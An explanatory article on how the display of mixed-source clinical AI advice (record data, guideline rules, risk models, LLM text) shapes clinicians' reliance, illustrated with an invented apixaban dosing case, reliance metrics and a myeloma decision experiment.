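# How the presentation of mixed-source AI recommendations affects clinicians' judgement

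## What a mixed-source recommendation is and how reliance on it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a dose, or a test that is due. The oldest systems apply rules written by people, such as one that triggers a warning when two drugs on the same prescription interact. Later systems added statistical models, which compute a patient's risk of some event from the data on file. More recently, developers have added large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write answers, summaries and explanations. One piece of advice may now draw on several of these. A mixed-source recommendation is a single piece of advice built from two or more of four sources: the patient's record, a guideline rule, the output of a statistical model, and generated text.

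A clinician who reads a mixed-source recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. Sometimes the advice is right and the clinician's first idea was wrong, and sometimes the reverse is true. Designers control much of what the clinician sees, including whether the display names its sources, links statements to the values behind them, and explains the advice, as well as the order in which everything appears. Whether these choices help clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice depends partly on how the advice can be wrong, and the four ingredients fail in quite different ways.

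### Four sources, four kinds of failure

A patient record can establish what somebody observed, measured or wrote down about the patient on a certain day, but not whether the value is correct now. The value may have changed since, or someone may have copied it wrongly or entered it in the wrong unit. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is easy to get wrong. Product information that Pfizer hosts for the anticoagulant apixaban gives a single creatinine threshold as both 1.5 mg/dL and 133 micromole/L, so a number recorded in the wrong unit is off by a factor of nearly 90.

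A guideline rule can establish what an authority recommends for patients who meet stated conditions. The usual mistake is to apply it to someone who doesn't meet them. For example, the official US label for apixaban, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives a dose of 5 mg twice daily to reduce the risk of stroke in most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This reduction doesn't apply to the treatment of a clot in a deep vein, where the dose is 10 mg twice daily for a week and then 5 mg twice daily. Software that checked age and weight but not the reason for the prescription could therefore wrongly recommend the reduced dose for a patient with a clot.

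Statistical model output is a probability, score or prediction that a trained model computes from patient data. At best, it is an accurate estimate of how often an event happens among patients with similar data. A model is well calibrated if about 8 in 100 of the patients it assigns an 8% risk go on to have the event. If the model is poorly calibrated, the true figure might be 3 or 20 in 100, but the clinician still sees 8%. One cause of unreliable predictions is that a patient differs from those in the training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable model that predicts a low risk of malignancy for such a patient with high confidence, and a busy clinician who does not question it.

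Generated text can restate and connect information from the other sources, but it is not itself evidence about the patient. It typically fails by including fluent, plausible sentences that no source supports. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this by giving the LLM passages found by search to answer from, usually with citations. The answer may still not reflect those passages, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Generated explanations, the reasons an LLM writes for a recommendation, may also not be the reasons that produced it. For example, a rule engine can set the dose before the LLM writes the explanation.

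### An invented case: the right rule and an old weight

The patient and the software here are invented; the dosing rule is the real one from the label. A woman of 81 has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation and a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Her clinician means to prescribe apixaban at 5 mg twice daily. Her record holds a weight of 58 kg, entered 14 months ago, but she has since gained weight and is now 66 kg. The software reads her age and the old weight, counts two criteria, and recommends 2.5 mg twice daily. Next to the dose stand a bleeding-risk score, marked "high", and a paragraph from an LLM:

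> Given this patient's advanced age, low body weight and high bleeding risk, apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily is the appropriate dose, consistent with the approved labelling.

The rule is correct, and the software applied it correctly. The only error is the patient's weight, which was accurate 14 months ago but has since changed. At 66 kg, she meets only the age criterion, so the label's dose is 5 mg. If the clinician accepts the advice, she gets half the recommended dose of a drug she takes to prevent a stroke.

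The bleeding score may be sound, but bleeding risk is not one of the label's three criteria for the lower dose. In the paragraph, the score still reads as a further reason for that dose. If the score uses weight as an input, the same outdated weight entry affects two of the three reasons, and the apparent agreement between sources comes from a single error.

Then there is the wording. "Low body weight" comes with neither a value nor a date. A clinician who has just watched the patient step off the scales could catch "58 kg, entered 14 months ago" at a glance, whereas "low body weight" gives her nothing to compare. What the paragraph lacks is provenance: where a statement came from, meaning the document, author and date, and whether someone recorded, calculated or inferred it. Merging statements from different sources so that the reader can no longer see their provenance is evidence blending.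 (How often clinicians meet it in daily work is a matter for interviews and surveys.)

Reading the recommendation more closely wouldn't help much, because the same text would have been correct if the patient still weighed 58 kg. A clinician who does feel uneasy can't tell whether to doubt the rule, the record, the score or the prose, and each doubt calls for a different check. She might even reject the advice because she thinks the rule is wrong, which would save this patient but mislead her when she treats the next one.

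### Automation bias, trust and appropriate reliance

If the clinician simply accepted the 2.5 mg, that would be automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition in which people use computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). The apixaban case is an error of commission. If the weights were reversed, so that the record listed 66 kg for a woman whose weight had fallen to 58 kg, the reminder to reduce the dose would not appear. A clinician who had come to wait for such reminders would then prescribe too much, which is an error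 of omission.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted an incorrect automated electrocardiogram reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants followed in 10%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the remaining failures. It also reports a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which participants opened information that was enough to reveal the error but still made it. So printing the date beside the weight would give the clinician only a chance to notice the error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that complacency, a related problem, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for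 the operator's attention.

Trust is what a clinician says or feels about a system, as distinct from what the clinician does with its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Trust and reliance are related to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the system also followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the system. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a display that gets people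 to check the evidence could score poorly on a trust questionnaire.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinical research has often not measured this. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and two measured how far clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

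### The formulas for RAIR and RSR

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers usually have the participant answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. First answer, advice and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, because when the two agree nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the other four they build two ratios:

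**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the clinician was first wrong, the AI was right, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the clinician was first right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

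Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and neither is very informative alone. A clinician who follows every recommendation has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and ignoring every recommendation gives the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the two ratios beside cruder measures such as the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the system's. A clinician who always follows the system scores 100% on that measure. In the apixaban case, the clinician's first answer of 5 mg was right and the advice was wrong, so her decision counts towards RSR.

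One limitation of the method is that it needs an unaided first answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object that many real decisions never include one, and that people may anchor on their first guess once they have made it. The choice of participants is another limitation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

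A more serious gap for mixed-source advice is that RAIR and RSR don't count cases where the clinician's first answer agrees with the advice. Suppose the clinician had read the same outdated weight in the record and written 2.5 mg before seeing the software recommend the same dose. A display that showed the date of the weight might then prompt her to weigh the patient and prescribe 5 mg, as one would hope from naming the source. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they regard them as collaboration rather than reliance. But clinicians and software often read the same record, so an experiment that reported only these two ratios could miss much of the benefit of source attribution (showing the reader where a statement came from).

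### Equal accuracy, unequal reliance

Even so, the two ratios measure something that average accuracy misses. In an invented set of 100 decisions, the clinician starts out wrong and the AI is right in 20, and the clinician starts out right and the AI is wrong in 10. Two displays present the same advice.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Right answers kept, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
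| Right answers lost | 2 | 6 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 12 | 12 |
| RAIR | 70% | 90% |
| RSR | 80% | 40% |

Clinicians are equally accurate with either display. But of the ten correct answers that the AI contradicts, they abandon six with display B and two with display A.

Suppose the clinician and the AI were both right in 60 of the remaining 70 decisions and both wrong in 10, and nobody changed an answer. Clinicians alone then score 70%, the AI alone 80%, and clinicians with either display 82%. Schemmer and colleagues also offer a yes-or-no test, which counts reliance as appropriate whenever the assisted human outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Display B passes that test, but the case-by-case definition is more useful for patient safety.

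The difference between the displays also becomes clear when the AI performs worse. At a hospital whose patients suit the model less well, the AI might be right when the clinician is wrong in 10 cases, and wrong when the clinician is right in 20. If clinicians switch at the same rates as before, display A leads to 7 correct switches and 4 lost right answers, a net gain of 3. Display B leads to 9 correct switches and 12 lost right answers, a net loss of 3, so clinicians do worse than they would with no advice. The rates might change, since clinicians may grow warier of a system that errs more often, but nobody could have seen this risk from the original accuracy figure.

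Schoeffer and colleagues give another, starker hypothetical example in which an AI is right 70% of the time. People follow 30% of its recommendations under one kind of explanation and 90% under another, but final accuracy is 60% in both cases. The first group overrides every wrong recommendation but also many right ones, while the second overrides none of the wrong ones.

Real data show a similar trade-off, at least outside medicine. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% (99% confidence interval) compared with explanations that listed influential features, and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval) compared with no explanation. Both intervals are very wide, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

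In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 33 clinical studies measured performance, 26 of them mainly by accuracy. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished display A from display B in any of those 26 studies. Distinguishing them requires at least separate results for correct and incorrect advice, which 13 of the review's 45 studies reported.

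## Theory: why presentation could change a clinician's judgement

Clinicians can rely on the same advice differently depending on how it is displayed. One reason may be that some displays make the advice easier to check. A display may also make one piece of evidence look like two, or hide which statements a person recorded and which a model calculated or inferred. Researchers have tested the first explanation in experiments, mostly on lay people. The other two rest largely on argument.

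### The cost of checking

Clinicians can't check everything. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people generally avoid mental effort, and that fatigue, understaffing and competing demands make this understandable in clinicians. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong) as a choice between strategies. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or simply rely on the AI. People weigh the effort and benefit of each strategy, often unconsciously, and tend to pick the one that seems most worthwhile.

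Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words. The following inequality is an illustration of the idea and does not come from their paper. A clinician checks a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, as the clinician judges it, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check.

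Suppose a clinician would give up 200 minutes of her time to prevent a particular dosing error. She thinks a recommendation has a 5% chance of containing the error and that a check would reveal it 60% of the time. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes to her. She skips the check if she needs 8 minutes to find the relevant value in the record, but does it if the display links to the value and the check takes one minute.

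To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The task was to find which of four possible exits was the real one. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Showing the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. This fits the account, because following a line through a large maze takes far less effort than solving the maze.

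In another experiment, participants who saw the route as a line on the maze overrelied less than those who read the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up" and so on). In an exploratory analysis, overreliance was no lower with the written directions than with the AI's answer alone. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less when the stakes were higher, with a correct answer earning them 50 cents rather than one cent.

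*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the 24 where it did not, they failed to outperform both, and in the remaining three the explanation may have contributed nothing. But Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were public, so the pattern supports their argument less strongly than a successful prediction would. The explanations in the only clinical task on the list, sepsis treatment, did not allow verification.

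Clinical advice is rarely as easy to check as a maze. The misleading paragraph about apixaban in the invented case had no visible flaw like a route through a wall. Even a successful check may settle only part of the question. Fok and Weld point out that a route through a wall does not prove that no valid route exists. Likewise, a clinician who notices that the recorded weight is 14 months old knows that the reason for the lower dose is unsound, but the patient might still weigh 58 kg. A clinician who then rejects the advice without weighing the patient will sometimes reject a correct dose.

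### How a link can reduce checking

A link to a source lowers c, which led the first clinician to check, but it can also lower p, because advice with a citation tends to look more reliable. Suppose a second clinician can find the value in the record within 4 minutes without a link. A check is worth 6 minutes to her, so she would do it. If the display adds a citation and she then believes that only 0.5% of such recommendations are wrong, a check is worth 0.6 minutes to her, and she skips it even though it would now take only one minute.

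There is some evidence that citations reassure people in this way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without. Ding and colleagues report that this held even when the citations were random, although random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which links increased trust even when they were incorrect or invented. These findings are only indirect evidence about how a citation affects a clinician's estimate of error, because a trust rating is not an estimate of p and Ding's participants were members of the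 public.

People probably also check more when checking takes less effort. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time but clicked on them only about 12% of the time. Hovering is quicker than clicking, so the difference is consistent with effort limiting checking. But the study did not compare easier and harder ways of seeing the same evidence.

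The link also has to lead to the part of the advice that is wrong. If the apixaban recommendation linked to the official label, a clinician who followed the link would find the dosing rule quoted correctly, because the error is in the weight used to apply it. For this error, d would be close to zero however quick the check was, and she might become more confident in the wrong dose. A link to the weight and its date would be much more useful, though d would still be below 1 because people can open the relevant information and miss the problem.

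Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They consider it a good strategy for the person to accept the AI's answer when unsure, even on the rare occasion when that answer is wrong. A case-by-case measure of appropriate reliance would count that occasion as a failure. A display can therefore do harm by making p seem lower than it is, so that people check too little, but it can also waste their time by making p seem higher.

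People probably don't weigh costs and benefits in every case, though. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A purely cost-based account has trouble explaining this, because telling people that a system makes mistakes should raise p and so lead to more checking. The review gives attention a central role instead. A clinician who is busy with something else may never consider checking. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which nearly half of clinicians' errors with AI assistance were associated with automation bias, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

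If clinicians opened a source no more often when it was one click away than when it was five clicks away, that would count against the cost account. A fair test would have to measure the effort separately, however, because otherwise researchers could explain any null result by saying that the effort had not fallen enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, predicted that the drawn route would reduce overreliance in medium mazes. When it didn't, they suggested that those mazes might not have been hard enough, which may be right. Their last experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to participants, who valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

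### One score counted twice

A clinician who reads everything carefully can still misjudge a patient's risk if she treats two statements of the same evidence as independent. Suppose 10% of patients like hers have a disease, and a model flags her patient as high risk. The flag is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

In 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease. If the model flags 80 of these and 180 of the 900 healthy patients, then 80 of the 260 flagged patients, or about 31%, have the disease.

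Now suppose an LLM receives only the score and writes a paragraph on why the patient is at high risk. It would write much the same paragraph for all 260 flagged patients, so the chance of disease is still 31%. But the clinician may take the paragraph as a second, independent finding as strong as the score. A real finding of that kind would turn up in 64 of the 80 flagged patients with the disease and in 36 of the 180 without it, so 64% of the patients with the finding would have the disease. If she treats the paragraph as such a finding, she would raise her estimate from 31% to 64% without learning anything new about the patient.

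Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the score × likelihood ratio of the explanation, given the score

In this example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the score has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the score raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. An explanation that merely restates the score has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the score, so it should leave the odds unchanged. A clinician who gives the explanation a likelihood ratio of 4 instead gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. Bayes' theorem is standard, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study of clinicians.

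Double counting can also make a clinician too relaxed. If the model had returned a low-risk result with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, the chance of disease would fall from 10% to 2.7%. A clinician who counted that result twice would put the chance at 0.7%.

In a mixed-source recommendation, the sources may overlap only partly. For example, a bleeding-risk score and a dosing rule may both use the patient's weight, while the score also uses information that the rule does not. Suppose a second source has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own but only 1.5 once the clinician knows the score. The correct estimate is then 40%, which is between the estimates she would reach by ignoring the second source and by counting it in full. To work this out, she would need to know what the sources have in common, and she can't learn that from their names alone.

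Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, comes close to this point when he argues that a generated explanation is another output that somebody has to evaluate. Reading it does not remove the need to verify the system behind it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a well-calibrated clinician as one who treats the AI's output as a single piece of evidence, though he calls this part of his framework a hypothesis. A clinician who followed that rule would not count the score and its explanation as separate pieces of evidence.

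People can make the same mistake when they look for confirmation elsewhere. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. When participants checked its answers, they often turned to the same sources Copilot had used. This can reveal that Copilot misquoted a source, but not that the source was wrong. An LLM that repeats the clinician's own suggestion would not provide an independent second opinion either.

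Some explanations do add evidence. If an explanation states the weight used to calculate a score, and the clinician knows that the weight is out of date, she has a good reason to change her estimate. She risks double counting only to the extent that the explanation repeats what she already knows.

An experiment could test this by asking clinicians for a probability after showing some of them only the score and others the score with a paragraph that restates it. If both groups gave similar estimates, double counting would not be a practical problem. If the paragraph raised the estimates, clinicians might just be taking the score more seriously, and those who had given it too little weight might move closer to the correct 31%. A third group could see the score and the same paragraph with a note that the paragraph contains no new information. If the note brought the estimates back down, double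 counting would be the more likely explanation.

### Recorded, calculated or inferred

The apixaban paragraph presents a recorded weight, a calculated bleeding risk and an inferred dose in the same confident wording, so the reader can't easily tell which to question first.

In a hypothetical summary of 20 statements, software copied ten from the record and an LLM inferred the other ten. The copied statements are correct 95% of the time and the inferred ones 70% of the time. If the reader can't tell them apart, the best she can do is treat each statement as 82.5% likely to be correct, which is too low for the copied statements and too high for the inferred ones. If she has time to check five statements, and each check reveals whether the statement is true, she would find an average of 0.9 errors by picking at random. If labels let her check only inferred statements, she would find an average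 of 1.5.

Greengrass gives examples of how useful doubt can disappear when software condenses information. A handover summary may preserve the facts but leave out the uncertainty, the alternative diagnoses and the findings that should make someone reconsider. The next clinician then sees a firmer diagnosis than the previous one intended. A confidence display may reassure clinicians without helping them judge the advice if it doesn't also show which data are missing or what the model's limits are. Greengrass uses these examples to support a design proposal and does not report experiments on them.

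A label is most useful when the reader can act on it. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that highlights text to support its answer. A reader can verify Einstein's birthplace from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't verify that a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the rest of the review may be scathing. A dated weight is more like the birthplace, since the clinician can read the entry and weigh the patient again. Labelling a bleeding-risk score as a calculation reminds the clinician that it's an estimate, but she can't look up whether this patient will bleed.

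If hidden origins are a real problem, labels should make clinicians more suspicious of wrong inferences without making them equally suspicious of correct record entries. If labels changed suspicion of everything by the same amount, they would be acting as a general warning or reassurance. Readers may also take "recorded" to mean "true". In the apixaban case, the record contained a weight of 58 kg that was no longer correct.

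### The case against separating the sources

Separating the sources could make a recommendation harder to use. Sánchez estimates that working memory holds about four chunks of information. A fully separated apixaban recommendation would contain the patient's age, the weight and its date, the creatinine value, the reason for the prescription, the dosing criteria and the bleeding score. According to Greengrass, clinicians with overloaded working memory may consider fewer possibilities and become less sensitive to evidence against their first idea. The added information could therefore make clinicians less likely to notice contrary evidence, even when the display shows it. Comparing treatments would add more information, because evidence for one drug can't show that it is better than two others.

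Clinicians may also read selectively. A clinician who already has 5 mg in mind could open only the source that supports it, whereas a merged paragraph would at least show her the argument for 2.5 mg. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort to use and can reinforce existing biases.

Perhaps most importantly, a clinician may have turned to the tool because she had no time to combine the sources herself. Presenting them separately gives that work back to her, and she might do it badly. She would have to notice, for instance, that the dosing rule and the bleeding score use the same weight. Two separate boxes could even encourage double counting, because they look more independent than two halves of a sentence. Janhonen and colleagues add that clinicians may see verification tasks as pointless rubber-stamping, and that prolonged overload can lead to avoidance.

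Thinking harder about AI advice does not guarantee better judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on measures that forced people to think harder, for example by making them wait for an explanation. These measures reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers but also on its correct ones. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so clinicians might resist a display that helped them.

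Separating the sources also adds reading time to every recommendation, but helps only when something is wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong, and separation adds 30 seconds of reading to each. Clinicians then spend an extra 50 minutes reading for every wrong recommendation. If separation raises the chance of catching the error from 20% to 60%, each additional error caught takes 125 minutes of extra reading. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that full separation could be worth the time for a dose that affects the risk of stroke, but not for a routine reminder.

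A defender of separation could reply that merged text only appears to save the clinician this work. The apixaban paragraph combines the sources wrongly, because it counts bleeding risk as a reason for the lower dose. A clinician who can't see how the LLM combined the sources has no practical way to correct such a mistake. Janhonen and colleagues argue that a system is making the decision in the clinician's place, whatever its vendor calls it, if nobody could assess the factors behind its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time.

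That reply is stronger for an outpatient prescription than for a procedure in which someone has to act immediately. Greengrass similarly says that a clinician may have time to examine a risk estimate in an outpatient clinic but little chance to question an explanation during a time-critical procedure. In an emergency, showing the sources separately would give the clinician more to read but no realistic chance to check them.

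The objections about reading load and lost synthesis apply most strongly to displays that split the sources into different panels. A designer could instead keep the synthesis and mark the origin of each statement within it:

> Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily is recommended because the patient's age (81) and weight (58 kg, recorded 14 months ago) meet two of the three criteria for this dose. The bleeding score, which uses the same weight, is not one of the criteria.

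The clinician can read this in a few seconds and doesn't have to combine anything herself. It shows her which value to check and warns her against counting the weight twice. It works only if the software has information about which inputs the rule and the score share, which an LLM given only their outputs may lack.

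## Experiments with separate, labelled or conflicting sources

When a display keeps its sources separate, clinicians can see when they disagree. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested how physicians respond to such disagreement. They gave 32 physicians a web page with clinical trial results in one panel and a statistical model's predictions in another, and asked them to choose between two treatments for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The trial results always favoured the same treatment, but the model's predictions sometimes did not. When the model predicted no survival benefit from the treatment favoured by the trial, most physicians usually followed the model.

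### Twelve versions of one patient

Every scenario concerned a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma and a choice between "treatment red" and "treatment blue". The researchers invented both the trial and the model. In the trial, patients on red went longer without their disease getting worse, and the two treatments had comparable side effects. Hussain and colleagues varied four facts about the man, each of which controlled one feature of the evidence:

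- **Physical fitness** decided whether the trial applied to him. If he was fully active, he met its entry criteria and the page showed a green banner. If he was capable of only limited self-care, he did not, and a warning replaced the banner.
- **Chronic kidney disease** decided whether the model applied to him. If he had it, the training data contained no similar patients.
- **High-risk genetic changes in the cancer** made the model predict no survival benefit from red.
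- **Chronic lung disease** made the model predict worse side effects. These usually came from red, but in scenarios J and L they came from blue, partly to check that participants were not just learning that bad news always concerned red.

Four facts with two values each give 16 combinations. The researchers left out the four in which the trial applied to the patient but the model did not.

The physicians saw the evidence in three tiers. Tier 1 was the trial alone. Tier 2 added the model's predictions for this patient. Tier 3 added a text on whether the training data included similar patients and how well the model had performed on patients from other institutions. After each tier, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The last two columns of the table give the results for tiers 1, 2 and 3 in order.

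| Scenario | Trial applies | Model applies | Predicted survival benefit from red | Predicted side effects | Physicians choosing blue, out of 32 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | like the trial | 0, 0, 2 | 7.3, 7.5, 7.8 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | worse with red | 2, 9, 8 | 7.1, 6.0, 6.6 |
| C | yes | yes | no | like the trial | 0, 21, 22 | 7.2, 6.3, 6.8 |
| D | yes | yes | no | worse with red | 0, 28, 29 | 7.3, 6.3, 7.0 |
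| E | no | yes | yes | like the trial | 5, 4, 5 | 6.0, 6.5, 7.2 |
| F | no | yes | yes | worse with red | 7, 17, 18 | 6.3, 5.7, 6.3 |
| G | no | yes | no | like the trial | 7, 25, 27 | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4 |
| H | no | yes | no | worse with red | 6, 29, 31 | 5.8, 6.4, 7.6 |
| I | no | no | yes | like the trial | 5, 3, 8 | 5.8, 6.6, 5.9 |
| J | no | no | yes | worse with blue | 11, 4, 10 | 6.2, 7.3, 5.5 |
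| K | no | no | no | like the trial | 7, 30, 29 | 5.9, 6.4, 5.5 |
| L | no | no | no | worse with blue | 11, 5, 14 | 5.9, 6.8, 5.5 |

### Most physicians switched at tier 2

In scenarios C, D, G, H and K, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and no extra side effects from blue. In each of these scenarios, most of the 32 physicians switched from red to blue at tier 2, from 18 in scenario G to 28 in scenario D. Overall, they switched in 113 of 160 decisions (71%). At that point they had read nothing about whether the model's training data included anyone like the patient.

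Fewer physicians switched when the model agreed with the trial about survival and disagreed only about side effects (9 in scenario B and 12 in F). This fits their written comments, in which they generally said they put survival first.

Tier 3 changed few of these decisions, even in scenario K, where it gave a strong reason to reconsider. After seeing the model's predictions, 30 physicians chose blue. They then learned that the training data contained no similar patients. Their average rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.6 to 4.8 out of 10, but 29 still chose blue. The same warning had more effect in scenarios J and L, where 6 and 9 physicians changed their choice. Physicians may give up a doubtful prediction about side effects more readily than one about survival, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

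Hussain and colleagues report that physicians were more confident when the two sources agreed, but the evidence is modest. In the three scenarios with full agreement (A, E and I), confidence rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points when the model's predictions appeared. None of these increases was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, although the total increase over all three tiers in scenario E was significant. When the trial applied to the patient and the model disagreed with it, confidence fell by about a point, then partly recovered once physicians read that the training data included similar patients.

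However, disagreement did not always reduce physicians' confidence. In scenario H, the model applied but the trial did not, and the model's predictions about both survival and side effects counted against red. Confidence rose from 5.8 to 7.6, which seems sensible.

### Whether the switching was automation bias

Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign of automation bias, which may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The patient was invented and had no outcome, so neither treatment can be counted as correct, and nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the results. A good prediction for one patient may also be a better guide than a trial average, especially for a man who could not have entered the trial.

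Only the first scenario can test the claim that physicians switched before they knew anything about the model's quality. Each physician worked through all 12 scenarios, and each scenario included a tier 3 text on training and validation, so from the second scenario onwards they had already read about how the tool's models performed.

Scenario K is better evidence of overreliance, because the physicians stuck with the model's prediction after learning that it had little basis for this patient. But the trial did not apply to the patient either, so going back to red would not have been clearly right.

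It's also unclear how strongly the model favoured blue. In scenarios C, G and K, the researchers describe its output as showing no survival benefit from red and side effects similar to those in the trial. By this description the two treatments were about equal, so a physician who believed the model completely would have had no reason to prefer blue. But Hussain and colleagues call blue the treatment that the model supported, so the curves on the screen may have favoured it. If they did not, many physicians treated the lack of a benefit from red as a reason to choose blue, although neither source gave them a reason to do so.

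### Why separate panels were not enough

The separate panels made the conflict visible but did little to help physicians decide which source deserved more weight. The labels may even have pushed them towards the model. The page called the trial data "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the predictions seem more personally relevant. Both labels were accurate, but physicians naturally want evidence about the patient they are treating, and "Patient Level" doesn't indicate that the numbers are estimates or that the model may not have been trained on similar patients.

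The warnings also came at different times. A physician learned that the trial did not apply to her patient as soon as she saw its results, but she had already used the model's predictions to choose a treatment when she learned that the model did not apply.

When the second warning did appear, it came with reassuring statistics. The tier 3 text gave a concordance index for the survival models, which measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they have the event. The score was 0.91, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One physician interviewed afterwards called the lack of similar patients "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". This is a mistake, because an average over other patients can't show how the model performs on a kind of patient that its training data lacked. But the mistake is easy to make when a display shows the warning beside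 the score and doesn't explain that the score may not apply to such a patient.

Many of the physicians also lacked the background to judge the model. They rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for interpreting survival results from trials. In scenarios C, E and I, they saw a fourth tier, which reported whether the model could reproduce the trial's results in a matched group of patients from outside the trial. When they were told in scenario E that the model had failed this test, their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 5.8, but 26 of the 32 still chose red, compared with 27 before. When asked later what the test had involved, 20 of the 32 were unsure or answered incorrectly.

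Hussain and colleagues conclude that most participants could not describe the checks they had just used. However, the question covered only this unusual test, not the more familiar validation figures in tier 3. Clinicians can also make reasonable use of a result without being able to explain the method behind it, as they often do with laboratory tests. The finding is still a concern for designers who hope that clinicians will assess a model for themselves if the display provides enough information.

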